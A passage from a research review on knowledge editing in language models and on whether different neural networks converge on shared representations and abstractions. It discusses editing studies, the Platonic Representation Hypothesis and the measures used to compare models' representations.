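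Recent scores on RippleEdits itself remain low, but the samples are tiny. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that generate text by filling in masked words. An improved editing method made more edits succeed. However, on the facts that both the old and new methods edited successfully, accuracy on logical consequences stayed at 33% for one model (nine edits) and 50% for the other (eight edits).

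An editor can also be trained to make changes spread. *PropMEND* (2025) trains a second network to adjust each weight update so that the edited model can answer questions that depend on the new fact. It reached 64.0% on questions like those in its training, but only 17.7% in the hardest test on unfamiliar material. The higher score shows that some earlier failures came from the editing method, but the drop on unfamiliar material suggests that the editor learned particular connections between facts rather than a general way to update a world model.

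Fine-tuning has a similar problem. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that models generally used the same information more flexibly when it was in the prompt than when they were fine-tuned on it. Fine-tuning improved when the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn from the prompt. According to *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), the mechanism that lets a fine-tuned model infer that someone who lives in Paris speaks French also leads it to false conclusions when the facts in its training data have no causal connection.

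The most direct recent evidence on hierarchies comes from *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invented eight entities with nonsense names and arranged them in a tree with three levels of division, where entities on the same branch shared invented properties. They mixed sentences about these entities into the ordinary training text of language models. One extra property appeared with only one entity. For that entity's closest relative, the models assigned this property a higher probability than properties that had appeared only with more distant entities. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training data.

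Here the change spread from one member to another, and the categories had no names to edit. Entities on the same branch also developed similar internal representations. A property could therefore spread between them through that similarity, as in Saxe and colleagues' deep linear networks, without the model using a separate representation of the category.

Sobotka and colleagues also found that the effect was weaker in larger models trained on the same data, possibly because larger models memorise each fact sooner. This complicates Ruthenis's second explanation, that a unified world model appears as models become more capable. Cohen and colleagues had found the opposite for ROME edits, which spread better in larger models. The two studies measured different things, and neither tested models close to the most capable current ones.

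Researchers can also change a concept by intervening on activations while the model runs. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* describes an experiment that subtracts a "part of France" vector from the model's representation of Paris, adds one for Germany, and checks whether the model now completes "Paris is part of" with "Germany". Like TAXI, this moves a member, but it tests only the new membership and not what should follow from it, such as the language people speak in Paris. It also concerns parts of a country rather than kinds of country. *ExpertLens* (2025) finds that many of the units associated with specific concepts such as "dog" are also associated with "animal". The pattern disappeared when the researchers paired "animal" with items of clothing. Shared units could let a change to "animal" reach "dog", but the overlap alone doesn't show that it would.

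### A missing abstraction or a missed edit

When an edit to "cheese" doesn't change what the model says about cheddar, the model may store its facts about each cheese separately and never use a general concept. Or it may use a general concept that the edit left unchanged, because the edit altered only how the model continues sentences about the word "cheese". Separate storage fits Ruthenis's second and third explanations, and an unchanged concept fits the first. The results from prompts make it unlikely that models have no usable categories, but a model may use a category for new information in a prompt and still rely on separately stored facts about familiar things.

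An experiment could tell these apart by controlling how the model learns each fact. The researchers would use invented entities, as Sobotka and colleagues did, but give the categories names. They would teach the model which entities belong to each category, state some properties only of the category, and state others only of each member. The test would then have four steps:

1. Ask whether the members have the properties stated only of their category. If the model doesn't say so, it isn't inheriting these properties, and there is nothing for an edit to reach.
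2. Find the part of a member's activations that represents its category, using the copying method of Rodriguez and colleagues. Swap this part between members of two categories and see whether the category's properties change with it.
3. Edit one of the category's properties in the weights, confirm that the model's statements about the category have changed, and ask about the members again.
4. Repeat the questions for an entity that closely resembles the members but belongs to another category. If its answers change as much as theirs, the edit is spreading by resemblance.

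| Swapping the category changes members' properties | Editing the category changes members' properties | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the category, and the edit reached it |
| Yes | No | The model uses the category, but the edit missed it |
| No | No | The model stored the properties with each member |
| No | Yes | The edit spread by resemblance, or by a route that the swap missed |

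The properties taught separately for each member are a control, because neither the swap nor the edit should change them. The third row is the hardest to establish, because the researchers might have failed to find the right part of the activations. They could check their method by stating a new property of the category in a prompt. If the swap controls inheritance there but doesn't affect the properties from training, the failure is more likely to reflect how the model stored those properties.

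Rodriguez and colleagues suggest a related experiment on existing models to measure whether and how an edit affects the activations that control inheritance. The result would be harder to interpret for familiar categories, because nobody knows which facts about cheddar the model learned from sentences about cheddar and which it infers from facts about cheese.

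## Whether different models share the higher levels

Even if one model answers questions about cheddar partly from a general concept of cheese, another might group foods by the meals they belong to. To test convergence, researchers have to compare how different models group their categories.

### Comparing neighbours

Researchers can't compare two networks' activations number by number, because each network learns its own axes and may have a different number of them. They can give both networks the same items and compare how each one arranges them. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap does this with lists. For each item i, let A(i) and B(i) be the k items closest to it in the two networks. The score is the average share of each list that also appears in the other:

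score = (1/n) Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

For n items and two unrelated networks, the expected score is k/(n − 1).

Suppose an image network is given twelve photographs, of four dogs, four trees and four cars, and a language network is given their captions. The dogs are a standing spaniel, a running spaniel, a standing terrier and a running terrier. The image network places dogs in the same pose closest together, while the language network places dogs of the same breed closest together. The image network places dogs nearer to cars than to trees because dogs and cars both appear on streets, while the language network places dogs nearer to trees because both are living things. The table shows the overlap between the two networks for any one dog.

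| k | Image network's list | Language network's list | Overlap | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The other dog in the same pose | The other dog of the same breed | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3 | The other three dogs | The other three dogs | 1 | 0.27 |
| 7 | The other dogs and the cars | The other dogs and the trees | 0.43 | 0.64 |

The score measures agreement on closest neighbours at k = 1 and on broad categories at k = 3. Only k = 7 tests how the categories relate to each other, which a second-order abstraction such as "living thing" depends on. The perfect score at k = 3 therefore doesn't show whether the models agree on those relations.

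### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, they found that those that solved more of a standard set of tasks had more similar representations. They then compared language models with vision models, using captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models.

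Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised world where every type of observation captures each event completely. There, certain networks that learn which observations occur together will represent the similarity of a and b, up to a constant, as

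log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

This measures how much more often a and b occur together than by chance. If photographs and captions both record every event, these frequencies are the same for both, so the two networks agree at every level, from dog breeds to living things.

Real photographs and captions contain different information. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The difference may matter more at higher levels of abstraction, since a caption can use the word "animal" but a photograph of an animal always shows a particular one.

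In Huh and colleagues' main comparison, the highest overlap between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16. They compared each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so those two models shared about 1.6 of the ten on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. The overlap also doesn't show at which level of abstraction the models agree, because an item's ten nearest neighbours may only be things of the same general type.

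### Agreement at different levels

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) tested this by adding more candidates. A vision model and a language model had an overlap of 0.135 for lists of the ten closest items when there were 1,024 items to choose from, but only 0.008 when there were 15 million. The overlap stayed stable when the lists instead covered the closest 1% of items at each collection size. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so crowding alone can't explain the fall. The vision and language models seem to agree roughly on what an item is like but disagree about its closest matches.

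The link between capability and similarity to vision models is also limited to this coarse level. Among a million items, better language models matched vision models more closely when the lists of neighbors covered the closest 1%, but not when they contained only ten items. Even with the original 1,024 items, recent language models did not continue the upward trend when capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though they partly did on measures closer to text prediction.

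Koepke and colleagues then used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, to compare several levels. They ranked the distances between items in each model and calculated the correlation between the rankings. The table compares the results with those for pairs of vision models.

| What they compared | Agreement between vision and language |
|---|---|
| Images within one class | 77–85% of the level for vision pairs |
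| Averages of whole classes | 0.79, against 0.94 for the weakest vision pair |
| All images together | 51–58% of the level for vision pairs |

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share coarse structure but organise fine details differently. The fall in neighbour overlap supports this better than the table does, because in the table the agreement on class averages is 84% of the figure for the weakest vision pair, and the relative agreement within classes is about the same.

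The comparison of class averages comes closest to testing second-order abstractions, because it can show whether both models place spaniels nearer to wolves than to lorries. But the researchers used human labels to decide which images to average, so the result doesn't show that the vision model forms these classes on its own. A correlation of 0.79 could also come mostly from a few very broad distinctions. When Koepke and colleagues compared individual images, the correlation was 0.75 using only the three strongest patterns of variation in each model, but 0.55 using all the patterns.

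None of the studies discussed here tests the intermediate levels separately. Two models could both separate animals from vehicles but group the animals differently. ImageNet takes its classes from the WordNet hierarchy, so researchers could average each model's representations of the classes under each parent category and compare the models one level at a time.

### Calibration and spanning trees

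Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one network with those in the other. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA can give high scores to unrelated representations, especially when they have many dimensions relative to the number of items. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which further inflates the scores of deep networks.

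Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, then repeating the whole comparison many times. They set a threshold that the shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time, and rescale:

calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Any score below the threshold becomes zero. Suppose a small network scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a larger one scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65. The larger network has the higher raw score, but its calibrated score is 0.14, compared with 0.20 for the smaller one.

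Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on local neighbourhoods and find little evidence of convergence on a global arrangement. But they also used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their "local" neighbourhoods are at the same coarse level that Koepke and colleagues identified.

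*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, gives another reason to distrust raw CKA. It reports an average score of 0.864 for untrained networks with random weights and 0.612 for trained ones, and attributes the agreement that remains after training to shared architecture and data. Networks can therefore get a high score without learning anything. This doesn't show that trained networks agree for the same reason, since an untrained network may just preserve similarities already in its input.

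*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the calibration can itself remove or reverse a real trend when applied to the best match among many layers, because the threshold depends on the layers with the most effective dimensions. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its original direction after calibration. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

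*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) looks for global agreement between models by comparing their minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree starts with the shortest link between any two items, then repeatedly adds the shortest link that joins two separate groups until every item is connected. The more links two models' trees share, the more the models agree. All 204 pairs of vision and language models agreed more than expected by chance, and agreement generally rose with model size. The paper concludes that convergence extends to the global structure.

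But most links in such a tree are local. If the twelve photographs form a separate cluster for each of the three categories, the tree has nine links within categories and only two between them. Two models could disagree about both links between categories and still score 9/11, or 82%. In the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues studied, about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but there was no established trend with model size. Those links include the ones between large groups, so the evidence that larger models increasingly agree about such groups is weak.

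You et al. also required the lengths of shared links to match. When a 1% difference in length cut a link's weight to about 37%, less than 6% of the original score remained. A low score is unsurprising under such a strict requirement. A more informative result is that the increase in agreement with model size also weakened as the requirement tightened.

Differences in distances matter less for natural abstractions than for the Platonic hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell's agreement theorem requires only that each learner's latent be a function of the other's, and stretching the distances can preserve this relation. Shi and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that two training objectives can produce distances that differ in size but not in order. Several predictions from their simplified models failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorems' conditions, so this may not be the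 usual reason distances differ.

### Translation and feature matching

Researchers can also use model stitching to test whether one network can use another's representations. They connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned transformation, then check whether the combined network still works. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Lenc and Vedaldi, in which the early layers of image networks were more interchangeable than the later ones. If later layers contain more abstract concepts, this is a reason to expect less convergence at higher levels. But later layers are also closer to each network's particular task, which could explain the difference.

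Stitching needs data to fit the transformation, but Jha and colleagues (2025) translate between models' embedding spaces without any examples of the same item in both. An embedding space is the space of vectors in which a model represents its inputs. The method learns a translation in each direction. Translated vectors must look like typical vectors in the new space, and translating them back must recover the originals, a requirement called cycle consistency.

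Cycle consistency can't guarantee a correct translation. If the groups of vectors for dogs and trees had the same shape and the same position relative to everything else, a translator could swap them in both directions without penalty. A successful translation therefore suggests that the two spaces share a distinctive overall arrangement, which would include relations between categories, but it doesn't show how much the success depends on those relations rather than on finer structure. Koepke and colleagues caution that studies of alignment without paired data have used restricted settings, such as collections with only 100 classes.

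Matching individual features is a more detailed test. Huh and colleagues describe work by Dravid and colleagues, who found "Rosetta Neurons", single units that respond to the same patterns in several vision models. For language models, researchers usually need sparse autoencoders to extract the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the same network and data learn different features even when only their random starting weights differ.

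The network was the same each time, so the mismatch must come from the autoencoders. Researchers who find few matching features between two networks therefore need to know how many would match between two autoencoders trained on the same network. Otherwise they may mistake a difference between the autoencoders for a difference between the networks. Two sets of features can also carry the same information in different combinations, as Eisenstat's theory of condensation predicts. The overall proportion of matches doesn't show whether the unmatched features are general or specific.

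### What the models might be converging on

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between models "already overwhelming", but notes that different measures give inconsistent results. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data, but disputes that this convergence points to a single underlying reality.

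Alternatively, the models may agree because they share human data. People choose what to photograph, usually objects of a convenient size, and write about the same objects. A vision model and a language model could both learn "car" because people photograph and discuss cars in regular ways. A network trained only on galaxies or folding proteins might form different categories. On this view, the agreement shows that models can recover a human view of the world, but not whether other learners would adopt it.

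A related objection comes from physics. To calculate the entropy of a gas, physicists can divide its possible states into cells and count how many cells fit what they observe. The laws of motion don't determine the size of the cells, and an observer with different instruments or interests might choose a different size. This choice is called coarse-graining. If even the standard example of a natural abstraction involves such a choice, agreement between observers may depend on what they have in common.

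Wentworth replies that a learner can do without natural abstractions, but it may then need enormous amounts of computation or data, for example to track every molecule in a kettle. It can also use an abstraction that needs little computation or data but doesn't fit the world, and then its predictions will be wrong. He argues that to reason accurately with little computation and data, a learner has to use natural abstractions, although learners can still differ in which ones they use.

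This is a good answer to the claim that all coarse-grainings are equally good. Most ways of dividing up the states of a gas produce quantities that are useless for predicting its behavior. But how useful an abstraction is also depends on what a learner needs to predict, which can vary with its senses and goals. Comparisons between models trained on photographs and text produced by people can't show how much this matters.

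### The same arguments one level up

The shared-data objection is stronger for second-order categories. Text contains sentences such as "a fir is a tree", so a language model can learn a human classification without working out what the species have in common. Vision models trained without captions provide a partial check. DINOv2, the vision model that Koepke and colleagues used for their class averages, learned from images alone, so shared words can't fully explain the correlation of 0.79. People's choices about what to photograph and which classes to use still could explain it.

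The argument from limited capacity, by contrast, may be weaker one level up. Suppose the imaginary forest had 1,000 trees of each of its three species. Describing every tree separately would take 27,000 bits. Storing each species' shared features once would reduce this to 12,015 bits, a saving of 14,985. Storing the features shared by all trees once, instead of once per species, would save only 6 more bits. Limited capacity would therefore strongly favor forming the abstraction "fir" but barely favor forming "tree".

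The concept of a tree becomes more useful when the learner encounters new species. The concept already supplies 3 of the 5 bits that describe each species, so the learner can make some predictions about a new one before studying it. The pressure to form second-order abstractions depends on how often a learner encounters new categories. A network trained on the same species throughout may never need them.

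When a grouping saves only a few bits, a learner also loses little by choosing a different one. A learner that groups trees by their uses instead of their biology might lose only a few bits, while one that mixed up individual firs and oaks would lose thousands. Observers with different interests therefore have more freedom to choose their own groupings at the second level, so the objection from coarse-graining is stronger there.

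Abstractions over rules could be an exception, because learners can find the same form of law in data that have no objects in common. Research is moving towards learned laws. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to networks that predict the effects of actions, an area it describes as largely unexplored. Researchers could test the idea more directly by training one network on simulated gravity and light, and another on electric force and sound, all of which weaken with the square of the distance. They would then give both networks a few measurements from an unfamiliar system that follows the same rule. If both learned it faster than similar networks trained on other types of law, neither human text nor shared objects could explain the result.
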